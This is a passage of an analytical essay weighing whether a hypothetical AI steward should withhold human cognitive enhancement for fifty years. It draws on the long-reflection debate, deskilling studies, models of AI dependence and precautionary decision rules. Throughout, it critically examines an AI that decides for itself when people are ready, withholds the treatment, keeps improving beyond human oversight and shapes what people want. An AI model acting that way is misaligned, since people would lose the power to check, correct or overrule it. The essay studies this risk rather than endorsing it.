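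*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill reasons from past moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, so people today are probably making equally grave mistakes without noticing. If humanity may last for billions of years, MacAskill thinks, 10,000 years of debate is like the few minutes that anyone should spend thinking before choosing a career. This is an option-value argument based on moral uncertainty.

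MacAskill's view of reflection supports the steward less than it might seem to. He imagined people with vastly more intelligence than they have now and said that a higher IQ, everything else being equal, seems "strictly good". In this version, enhancement helps people reflect, so withholding it would make the reflection worse. He also thought it would be reckless to tell very capable AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred AIs that offered arguments and left the judgement to people, at least at first. A steward that decided by itself when people were ready would not leave that judgement to them.

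In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), which *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes at length, the economist Robin Hanson called the proposal a "spectacularly bad idea". He argues that ordinary small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government much more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

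Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could remove the great risks before making any momentous decisions, or keep up such a pause for 10,000 years without harming people. According to the EA Forum entry, Stocker and Hanson also object that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions about global government, space and cognitive enhancement, which the reflection was supposed to inform. Humanity therefore cannot keep every option open while it makes itself safe.

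Ord answered part of this in a 2026 comment on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He said Hanson was attacking a "straw man", because neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed stopping all new technology. They would delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version or had learned the risk was unavoidable. People would then adopt whatever seemed worth adopting. Ord also opposes a formal structure for the process because, he says, people made moral progress over the past three thousand years without one.

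This narrower version avoids most of Hanson's objection about freezing society, but someone must still stop everyone from taking the radical steps. A steward could do that. In the fifty-year case it already controls the dangerous laboratories, so a pause on strong enhancement would need little new enforcement. Hanson's worry about the veto is harder to answer. He feared that a small group could prolong the pause, and a steward that controls the treatment could do so without anyone else's agreement.

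Even a pause that people could end might fail to teach them much. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war, trade and engineering have corrected people's mistakes, because those who misunderstood the world lost battles, lost money or built bridges that collapsed. In a static world, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or useful for condemning rivals. Without economic growth, people could gain only at one another's expense, so moral argument might become a way of claiming resources. The essay concludes that a pause could give people more time to think but make them worse at it. This argument is speculative and concerns a pause on growth, whereas a steward that withheld only strong enhancement could let trade and science continue. But if the steward also solved every practical problem for people, it would remove many of the same ways people discover their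 mistakes.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai is more pessimistic about people but more willing to wait. Dai thinks humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, overconfident about both and easy to manipulate, and that these faults look hard to correct even with help from AI or greater intelligence. Dai's main hope is that people have somehow made progress on them over a very long time and may continue to. If Dai is right, releasing the treatment would not quickly give people the wisdom to use it well, but fifty years would also be too short to gain that wisdom. Dai's view is therefore a poor argument for the steward's fifty-year delay.

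### An open option can be used badly

The calculation of option value assumes that whoever decides later will choose well. In the road example, waiting was worth 30 because the planner built only where people cared little about the forest. If the planner always misread the new information and built only where people treasured the forest, waiting would be worth −20.

Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, makes a similar criticism of the argument that humanity should first survive and leave the hard moral questions to its descendants. The argument works if those descendants are careful, kind and willing to change their minds, but in that case most of the worst outcomes are already unlikely. Gloor worries more that things will go wrong by accident and such people will never gain control, which would make the option of deciding later worth little. He still gives that option some weight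 because later generations will know more.

The same is true of a fifty-year delay. Keeping the treatment in reserve is most valuable if a well-informed public and an honest steward will make the decision when the delay ends. But by then a faction might have taken control of the steward and reserved the treatment for its own members. Or the public, having always lived under the steward's care, might turn down a safe treatment out of habit. If that refusal proved permanent, those who went without would lose as much as if enhancement had become impossible, so *f* should include the chance of a permanent refusal.

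Later generations might also release a dangerous treatment out of overconfidence or impatience. They could not undo that mistake, whereas a generation that wrongly refused a treatment could leave the choice to its children. This is an advantage of waiting, but only as long as the children can still adopt the treatment and would know why they might want it.

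## Can long reliance on an AI steward put parity out of reach?

In the earlier example, even a modest chance of foreclosure, *f*, made a one-year wait a mistake. Nobody has lived under an AI steward, so any estimate of *f* has to rest on mathematical models and experiments with much weaker machines.

Relying on a steward is not the same as foreclosure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence. By that standard, a population that has forgotten how to practise medicine but could learn it again has not lost parity for good. Dependence could cause a permanent loss in five ways:

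- People lose the skills that they leave to the steward.
- They can no longer judge whether its advice is good.
- They lose the power to insist on parity, even if they want it.
- They stop wanting it.
- The steward improves faster than enhancement could help them catch up.

Researchers have most closely studied deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they leave the work to a machine. It is also a large part of what Russell and Rousse fear when they write about enfeeblement.

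### A model of deskilling

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people's capability changes as they delegate work to AI. Capability, *H*, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full human competence). Delegation, *D*, is the share of tasks that people leave to AI. Capability changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning. People learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach full competence. The second part is forgetting, which increases with delegation. The constants *α* and *β* set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all competence start learning again.

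Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

where *K* is the AI's capability on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by *γ*. They also copy each other, so delegation grows with its average level in the population, *D̄*, at a speed set by *δ*.

If *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable states, one where people delegate nothing and keep all their capability and one where they delegate everything and have none left. Their starting point decides which state they reach, because people who delegate a lot get less practice and fall further behind the AI, which gives them more reason to delegate.

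Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation. The AI could do about 70% of tasks and was unavailable 5% of the time. People's average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. A small improvement in the AI around *K* = 0.85 therefore caused a collapse in human ability. This threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the other settings.

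An AI steward is more capable than people, so its *K* would be at least 1. At that level the equations no longer have a stable independent state, and people who delegate anything end up delegating everything. The exact threshold therefore matters much less in the fifty-year case than two of the model's assumptions, that people hand over whatever the AI does better and that they can barely relearn what they have lost. Under the second assumption, Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

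### What the experiments measured

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues used published studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS.

The study of students is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. In four 90-minute sessions, one group practised mathematics with textbooks and notes, another used an ordinary chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, and a third used a version that gave hints instead of answers.

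*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm.

Park and colleagues treat the 17% lower score as forgetting, but the students were still learning the material, so they had probably learned less in the first place. Over a long delay, this could matter more than forgetting, because children who grew up with a steward might never acquire skills their parents had.

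Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 of these examinations, The Hospitalist reports. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

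That is a worrying drop among experts, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random, and the mix of patients or something else may have changed at the same time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among the experienced doctors, the share changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Neither group's share after AI use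 differed significantly from its share before.

Timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is removed. Their trial could have missed a small loss, since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained experience by then. The trial is still the most direct evidence on recovery, and it does not suggest a permanent loss.

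The evidence on pilots shows that mental skills are more at risk than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read instruments and handle the controls well, even though few practised flying without any automatic guidance. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. All 16 had trained thoroughly in the older method of navigation, but none had practised it recently. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the mental tasks.

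Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Park and colleagues nevertheless read a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill over some twenty years. That rate came from a companion study, which the Flight Safety Foundation says used the same simulator sessions. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, is better evidence of forgetting. Its researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' handling skills had lasted well, but their mental skills had declined significantly.

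Handling skills may decline too. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine control of the aircraft. But parity depends mainly on the mental skills, because people must be able to notice when something is wrong in order to check a steward.

### Would lost skills stay lost?

Park and colleagues calculated each forgetting rate from a single result, such as the 17% drop in exam scores, so the model was bound to match that result. They acknowledge this and offer school results as the real test.

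The test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. With internet use as a proxy for delegation, the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores with only three fitted numbers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the equation also needs a starting score for each country. The count of three leaves these out, although the count for a rival model includes them. The fit is also only a correlation, and new curricula, changing populations and the pandemic could all have affected the scores.

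Even a perfect fit would not show that human ability can collapse, because the average score in richer countries fell gradually, from 500 to 472, and simpler models also describe that decline fairly well. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies have not yet tested.

The claim that dependence is practically irreversible rests largely on the value Park and colleagues assumed for *ε*, the relearning constant. If *ε* were zero, people who had lost all their capability could never regain any, because in this model they need some capability to learn. With any larger value, they recover. Park and colleagues give the recovery time as about 78 units in their main text but 2,000 in their supplement. With their settings and no delegation, their equation gives about 92 units to go from no capability to half of full capability. The 2,000 figure assumes that learning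 stays as slow as it is at the very start, but it speeds up as capability returns. Even if *ε* were ten times smaller, recovery would take only about 138 units.

The length of a unit is unclear. If it is a month, 92 units are less than eight years. At the yearly learning rate that Park and colleagues fitted to the school scores, recovery would take about 350 years, which would support their talk of centuries. But people learn faster than that. Every child starts out knowing no mathematics, and most learn the basics within ten years. The fitted rate describes how slowly national averages change in countries where children are already at school, not how quickly people could learn a forgotten subject from good teachers and books.

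Park and colleagues also argue that AI has already passed the threshold. They divide AI scores by expert human scores on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025), the newest system in their table. AI has since become far more capable, but the measure cannot show this because it is capped at 1. It is also a poor guide to delegation, since passing a law exam is different from doing a lawyer's job.

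The model still explains well how dependence can reinforce itself, but it gives much less reason to think that lost skills can never be recovered.

### Keeping some work free of AI

People could protect their skills by reserving some tasks for themselves. Park and colleagues simulated this for an AI with a *K* of 0.9. Reserving 20% of tasks raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people would still have lost most of what they had. Capability passed 0.5, which they treat as resilient, only when people reserved 40% of tasks.

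The right amount of practice depends on *β*/*α*, the rate at which a skill fades divided by the rate at which practice builds it. The last two columns of the table show solutions to the capability equation for people who do a fixed share of tasks themselves and delegate the rest. These columns are an adaptation of the model, and their ratios are only examples.

| Tasks kept free of AI | Capability in the simulation by Park and colleagues | Skill fades one-fifth as fast as practice builds it | Skill fades one-twentieth as fast |
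|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Practicing one day in five preserves most of a skill that lasts well, but when a skill fades quickly, practicing 10% of the time is almost useless and 30% keeps about half of it. A single rule for every kind of work would therefore waste effort on some skills and fail to protect others.

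To keep parity possible, a steward would have people practise most the skills they need to check its work, such as testing an argument, designing an experiment or running a laboratory. Nobody would have to suffer for this. Doctors, for example, could practise on simulated patients, as pilots do in simulators, while the steward treated the real ones. The Turkish experiment suggests that people also need to work things out for themselves, because students who could ask for the answer learned less.

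### Judging the steward's advice

People can misjudge advice even while their own skills are intact. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors without it scored 74%, and doctors who could consult it scored 76%, which was not a significant improvement. Some may have used it badly, but they evidently did not recognise good advice often enough to benefit. In another trial, doctors followed mistaken AI advice even though they had been trained in how such systems work.

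A steward would be harder to judge because it would make fewer mistakes, giving people less practice at spotting them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical example in radiology. Young doctors learn to read scans from the AI's markings, while older ones lose their unaided skill through disuse. Both groups then miss the errors that the AI misses and confirm its suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations.

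In this imagined case, agreement between people and the AI is no longer evidence that the AI is right. The same could happen with enhancement if people learned everything they knew about its dangers from the steward.

### Losing the power to insist

People might fully understand the steward, want parity and still be unable to get it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People who can only ask the steward for the treatment may still be able to choose their goals, but they can't achieve parity without its consent.

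In the fifty-year case, the steward controls the laboratories from the start, so people may never have had much power of this kind, but they could still lose what they have. An early steward might need people to maintain power stations and repair computers, which would give them something to bargain with. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this kind of dependence in an evolutionary model. In the model, AI systems that rely on people to restore them after failures can gain by helping people, provided people favour the systems that help. As the systems become able to restore themselves, the gain from helping shrinks and can disappear.

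Lo and Zhao also ask whether people would stay independent enough to control AI. In their model, each person either keeps the ability to live without AI or relies on it. Independent people have fewer children in normal times, by a fraction *c*. But in any generation there is a chance *r* that the AI fails, and then only independent people have children. If a share *s* of a lineage is independent, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

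*r* log[*s*(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *cs*)

A lineage with no independent members dies out the first time AI fails, while one with too many grows more slowly in every normal generation. Growth is highest when the independent share of the lineage, *s*, equals *r*/*c*, or 1 if *r* is larger than *c*. Here *r* is the fraction of human generations in which AI fails, and *c* is the fraction by which independence reduces a member's reproduction in a normal generation. If independence reduces reproduction by 30% and AI fails in 12% of generations, natural selection favours lineages in which 40% of members are independent.

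Lo and Zhao assume that people's ability to penalise AI systems that serve only themselves is proportional to the share of people who are independent. In their example, an AI lineage loses 20% of its growth by helping people, and a fully independent humanity could impose a penalty of 50%. At least 40% of people must then be independent for the penalty to outweigh that loss. AI generations are also much shorter than human ones. If each AI generation has a 1% chance of failure, there must be at least 13 AI generations in each human one for selection to preserve enough independence. If the chance is 0.2%, there must be at least 64.

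So the more reliable the AI is, the fewer people remain independent. If a steward failed only once in a thousand human generations, and independence carried the same disadvantage, selection would favour a population in which one person in 300 was independent, far below the 40% needed for control.

Lo and Zhao do not present these thresholds as forecasts, and they note that selection can take many human generations. A fifty-year delay lasts about two generations. But habits can spread much faster than genes, and people may copy neighbours who do well by relying on the steward. The assumption that control is proportional to the independent share also fits some tasks better than others. One person in 300 would still be about 27 million people, which is enough to study the steward's reasoning but may be too few to make it change course.

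In the same model, each person bears the burden of staying independent, but the control this provides protects everyone, so individuals have too little reason to do it. Lo and Zhao conclude that people may need institutions to maintain more independence than individuals would choose. These institutions could be responsible for reserved practice, but people would also need laboratories and sources of power that the steward could not switch off.

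### No longer wanting parity

There is less evidence about what people would want after decades of good care. In the equation for delegation, people delegate partly because others do, so living without the steward's help might come to seem odd simply because nobody did it. Chin and colleagues list giving up after a first failure as one way people can lose the ability to set goals. If the steward turned down a few requests for enhancement, people might stop asking, and later generations might not know that anyone had ever asked.

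Free medicine would slow this down. By the earlier estimate, more than 96% of the people alive at the start of the delay would still be alive after fifty years, and those who were adults at the start would remember deciding things for themselves. They might also remember war and illness, and be glad to have left all that behind.

Someone who understands what parity would involve may reasonably prefer a quiet life under a trustworthy steward, so not wanting parity isn't always a loss. But refusal puts parity out of reach when people refuse because they can no longer imagine it or because the steward has shaped what they want, and when their refusal also binds their children.

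### A steward that keeps improving

People could keep their skills and ambitions and still fall too far behind AI to reach parity. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system within days, while people and institutions need weeks, months or years to learn new skills and rewrite rules.

Suppose a treatment released today would bring people exactly level with the steward. If the steward then became 1% more capable each year, it would be about 64% above that level after fifty years. At 5% a year, it would be at more than eleven times that level. No real scale measures ability this way, but even slow improvement adds up over a long delay.

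The treatment could improve too, especially if the steward worked on it. But a brain has to fit inside a skull, and a child enhanced as an embryo needs many years to grow up, while an AI can run on more and faster computers. The steward's lead is therefore likely to widen if nobody limits it.

People could reach parity without matching the steward, however, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A mathematician can follow a proof that they would never have discovered. But nobody can break down the question of whether billions of people's values will stay stable into steps that are each easy to verify. Nobody knows how large a lead people could tolerate, and it probably varies by question.

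### Could enhancement repair the damage?

These fears may underestimate how much enhancement would help people catch up. People given a genius's memory and judgement could probably relearn in a few years what others had forgotten over fifty. A steward whose goal was their success could also teach them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 participants in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. Like the hint-giving chatbot in Turkey, the experiment suggests that AI can build skills that careless use of it would weaken.

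This is a convincing answer to the loss of skills, as long as people go back to using them. In the model by Park and colleagues, full dependence remains a stable state however capable the AI is. Suppose the steward is 1.5 times as capable as the best unenhanced people, and the treatment doubles the level that people can reach. On the new scale *K* is 0.75, so people can again be stably independent. But if they had already delegated everything, they would still get no practice and would remain dependent. The same treatment fifty years earlier might have kept them independent. This extends the model beyond what Park and colleagues used it for, but it is plausible that enhancement would make it easier to take work back from the steward and that people would still have to do it.

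The reply only partly answers the worry about judging advice. Enhanced people could follow harder arguments and notice more mistakes. But if the steward had taught them everything they knew, they might also have learned its honest errors. They could find these errors more easily if some people had kept doing their own research throughout the delay.

A willing steward could also limit its lead by improving itself only as fast as people could follow. But a slower steward might be less able to protect people from new dangers. If it decided that safety required it to keep improving, people might never catch up, however well it taught them.

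The reply does not address people's loss of the power to insist on getting the treatment. It assumes that the steward is willing to release the treatment and teach people to use it, but people need power of their own in case the steward is unwilling, either because it is mistaken about the danger or because a faction has captured it. Fifty years of excellent teaching would not help people who could not obtain the treatment.

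The risk that people will stop wanting parity also largely remains. A steward that respected their choices would let them refuse it. The steward could explain what they were giving up, but if it pressed them until they changed their minds, their new wish would be as much its doing as their refusal was.

The chance of foreclosure therefore depends less on how fast people forget than on who holds power during the delay, what people come to want and whether the steward limits its own growth. No one has measured the risk from any of these. If, for illustration, each had an independent 3% chance of putting parity permanently out of reach over fifty years, the total chance would be nearly 9%. In the earlier example with free medicine and lives made 10% better by enhancement, a fifty-year wait was worthwhile only if the chance was below about 7%, so these three small risks together would make waiting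 the worse choice.

The risk is unlikely to be the same every year. In the first few years, people still have their skills, their institutions and a clear memory of running their own affairs, so a short delay probably adds little to *f*. Later years add more if people have stopped practising and the steward no longer needs them for anything. Reserved practice would slow this, but it would protect parity only if people also kept a way to get the treatment that did not depend on the steward's goodwill.

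## What do precautionary principles say when both choices may be irreversible?

The fifty-year case is an example of two-sided irreversibility because acting and waiting can both cause permanent losses. The permanent loss from waiting is foreclosure, which would leave people safe and well cared for but in the permanent custody of a steward they could never check or overrule.

Precautionary principles are rules for preventing serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Much of their appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease and acted too late to prevent severe damage. The principles were written for pollution, food and medicine rather than enhancement, so they have to be adapted somewhat to fit the fifty-year case.

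### Uncertainty is no excuse

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of a weaker version of the principle. Under the declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

Nobody can prove that enhanced people would be dangerous, but under this rule, lack of proof is not a reason for anyone to dismiss the steward's warning, or for the steward to dismiss the danger of foreclosure. The steward should take cost-effective measures against both dangers, such as building defences and reserving some work for people. The rule doesn't settle whether a fifty-year delay is one of those measures.

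In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) calls the weak versions a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before acting. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the weak version is more than a truism because it rules out decision methods that lead to inaction whenever reliable probabilities are missing. A steward that followed Steel could not leave foreclosure out of its calculation merely because it had no figure for it.

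### Proving safety first

Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists adopted one such version at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) had already stated that when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed."

Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, nobody should release the treatment until someone shows that it is safe. But a small trial could not show whether the treatment made catastrophic attacks more common, so nobody could prove safety before a wide release. The strong version would therefore make the fifty-year delay permanent.

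Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids delay as well. Slow approval of new drugs protects patients from badly tested medicines but also denies them good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. If every option carries some risk, a rule against unproven risks forbids them all, including doing nothing. The philosopher Neil Manson objected more abstractly that, for all anyone knows, any precaution might lead to catastrophe in the long run.

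Manson's objection works only against a rule that counts every conceivable danger. According to Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Sunstein's objection still applies under this limit in the fifty-year case, because during a long delay people could quite plausibly lose the ability to reach parity.

Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacks a straw man, since most versions cover only severe dangers, and the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are usually unequal. Steel looked at supposed examples of excessive precaution and found that regulators had often done nothing. Where they had acted, the measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is a good defence of measures like these, but a fifty-year delay to human enhancement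 may be neither mild nor reversible.

The strong version forbids both choices, yet it seems to favour delay. Sunstein gives psychological reasons for this. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, tend to think of nature as benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. In this case, a terrible weapon is much easier to picture than a gradual loss of parity.

The verdict also depends on what people regard as normal. If the treatment had been on sale for years, the steward's ban would be the new activity, and the steward would have to prove the ban safe. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that whoever bears the burden of proof has a reason to gather evidence, and suggests that both sides share that burden. In the fifty-year case, the steward controls the laboratories, so only it can gather most of the evidence. It should therefore carry at least part of the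 burden instead of leaving it all to the enhancers.

### The least bad worst case

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more selective rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious if used everywhere. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on events, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the chance of getting 15 is 99%.

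Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, drawn from the philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes. They must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable. All the outcomes considered must be realistic.

The steward has a figure for the probability, one in a hundred, and should not be using maximin if that figure is sound. People who cannot check the figure might reasonably treat it as unreliable and use maximin themselves. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of foreclosure.

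The condition about gains is the most problematic. The worst outcome of delay, short of a disaster, is permanent custody, so that is the minimum people would have to accept. Someone content with a long, healthy life under a kind steward may care little about anything more, but someone who expects enhanced life to be ten times as good, or who objects to living at another's discretion, cares a great deal. Rawls also required the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable in itself, and permanent custody is not acceptable on Sparrow's view of freedom.

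Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On his reading, a person could badly want enhancement and still meet the condition if they thought nothing could make up for extinction. But others may think the same about permanently losing self-government.

Gardiner compares his rule to buying insurance. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. A delay that only slightly reduced people's welfare would resemble an insurance premium. If they might also lose parity, they would be exchanging one gamble for another.

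The remaining conditions are easier to meet. Extinction is unacceptable, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of it is realistic if the steward's estimate is at all reliable.

Even if all four conditions held, maximin would not support a fifty-year delay. Maximin ignores probabilities, and by the steward's figures a release in fifty years would still carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. Releasing now and releasing later therefore have the same worst outcome, and only a permanent refusal avoids it. Maximin would support the delay only if people treated a one-in-a-hundred risk as realistic and a one-in-a-thousand risk as too remote to count, and that cutoff would be hard to justify.

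In 2003, the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated an even stricter rule, which excludes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some limit. If extinction fell below the limit, the rule would exclude release at any date. If permanent custody did too, the rule would also exclude refusal, leaving no options. *There is no core to precaution*, which challenges Gardiner's rule, argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

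Minimax regret is a related rule that gives some weight to missed benefits. For each way things might turn out, people work out how far each option falls short of the best one. They then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table below uses illustrative values of 0 for extinction, 60 for permanent custody, 95 for parity fifty years late if the steward supplies medicine, and 100 for enhanced life with parity. It assumes that the steward's defences remove the danger completely.

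| What turns out to be true | Release now | Wait fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment is dangerous today | 0 | 95 |
| It is safe, and parity survives the wait | 100 | 95 |
| It is safe, but the wait puts parity out of reach | 100 | 60 |

Releasing now could turn out 95 worse than waiting, while waiting could turn out at most 40 worse than releasing now, so minimax regret favours waiting. Maximin also favours waiting, since the worst result of waiting is 60 and the worst result of release is 0.

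The two rules give different answers if custody is worth less than 5. At a value of 3, maximin still favours waiting, because 3 is better than 0, but minimax regret favours release, because waiting could fall short of release by 97. The rules also give different answers if the steward withholds medicine, which would reduce the value of a late release to about 30 for people alive today. Minimax regret then favours release at any custody value up to that of a late release.

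The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes missed benefits into account. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Hansson is probably right about what "precaution" means, but maximin ignores how much people give up, which makes it a poor guide for deciding on a fifty-year delay.

Peterson also argues that every serious precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) both revisit his argument. Alan Randall replies that Peterson assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and judge their relative likelihood, whereas the principle is meant for cases where they can't. A very capable steward might come close to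 meeting Peterson's assumptions. If so, it would have less need and less justification for relying on a precautionary principle than any human regulator.

### A precaution that passes its own test

For Steel, a precautionary principle combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution that people should take if the evidence of harm meets that standard. He also requires the precaution to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle that recommends it does not also forbid it, and efficient if it has the smallest drawbacks of the consistent precautions.

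A review of Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives two possible standards of evidence. A demanding standard requires precedents in which the technology caused the harm, while a very lenient one requires only that nobody has proved the technology harmless beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose the harm is any permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its future, which covers both extinction and custody. Neither has a precedent, so the demanding standard requires no precaution. The lenient standard requires a ban on the treatment. But nobody has proved that a fifty-year ban would not lead to permanent custody, so the lenient standard also forbids the ban, and the principle fails the consistency test.

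Steel proposes choosing a safety target, then looking for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent principle. A middling standard, such as a plausible mechanism with some supporting evidence, would not help much here because both dangers might meet it. Some people have sought weapons of mass killing, and pilots lose mental skills they don't practise.

Another remedy is to apply the precautionary principle only to extinction. It would then permit the fifty-year ban, unless delay also makes extinction more likely, as TsviBT believes it would in a world without a steward. But this remedy permits the delay by assuming that custody does not count, which is the point in dispute.

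A better remedy is to change the precaution. Because the first few years of delay probably reduce people's ability to reach parity only slightly, a short ban might pass where a fifty-year ban fails. Efficiency also favours milder measures. If monitoring weapons materials protected people equally well, a ban on enhancement would do needless harm, and a ban on a cure for dementia would be indefensible. Steel's version therefore supports precautions against enhanced wrongdoers but gives little support to a fixed fifty-year delay.

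Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes two replacements for the precautionary principle: paying to keep options open when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, and taking special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. The first relies on option value, which gives no clear answer when waiting can also close an option.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends the catastrophe principle partly on the grounds that politicians put off precautions that cost a lot now and bring benefits only in the distant future. The same tendency could lead them to neglect foreclosure, because a lost chance of parity might go unnoticed for decades, while a catastrophe might follow soon after release.

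### Tiny chances of vast losses

Most of the earlier calculations use expected value. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, this rule can always compare two dangers if people have figures for the probability and size of each loss. But when a possible loss is vast, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else.

On the impersonal view, which counts all future people, a fifty-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by one in twenty million. A steward that had already reduced the risk to one in a million could therefore justify another fifty years by promising to cut it by a further one in ten million. Its critics could reply that the same fifty years added a one-in-ten-million chance of permanent custody. Nobody could test either claim, so the decision would depend on two invented numbers.

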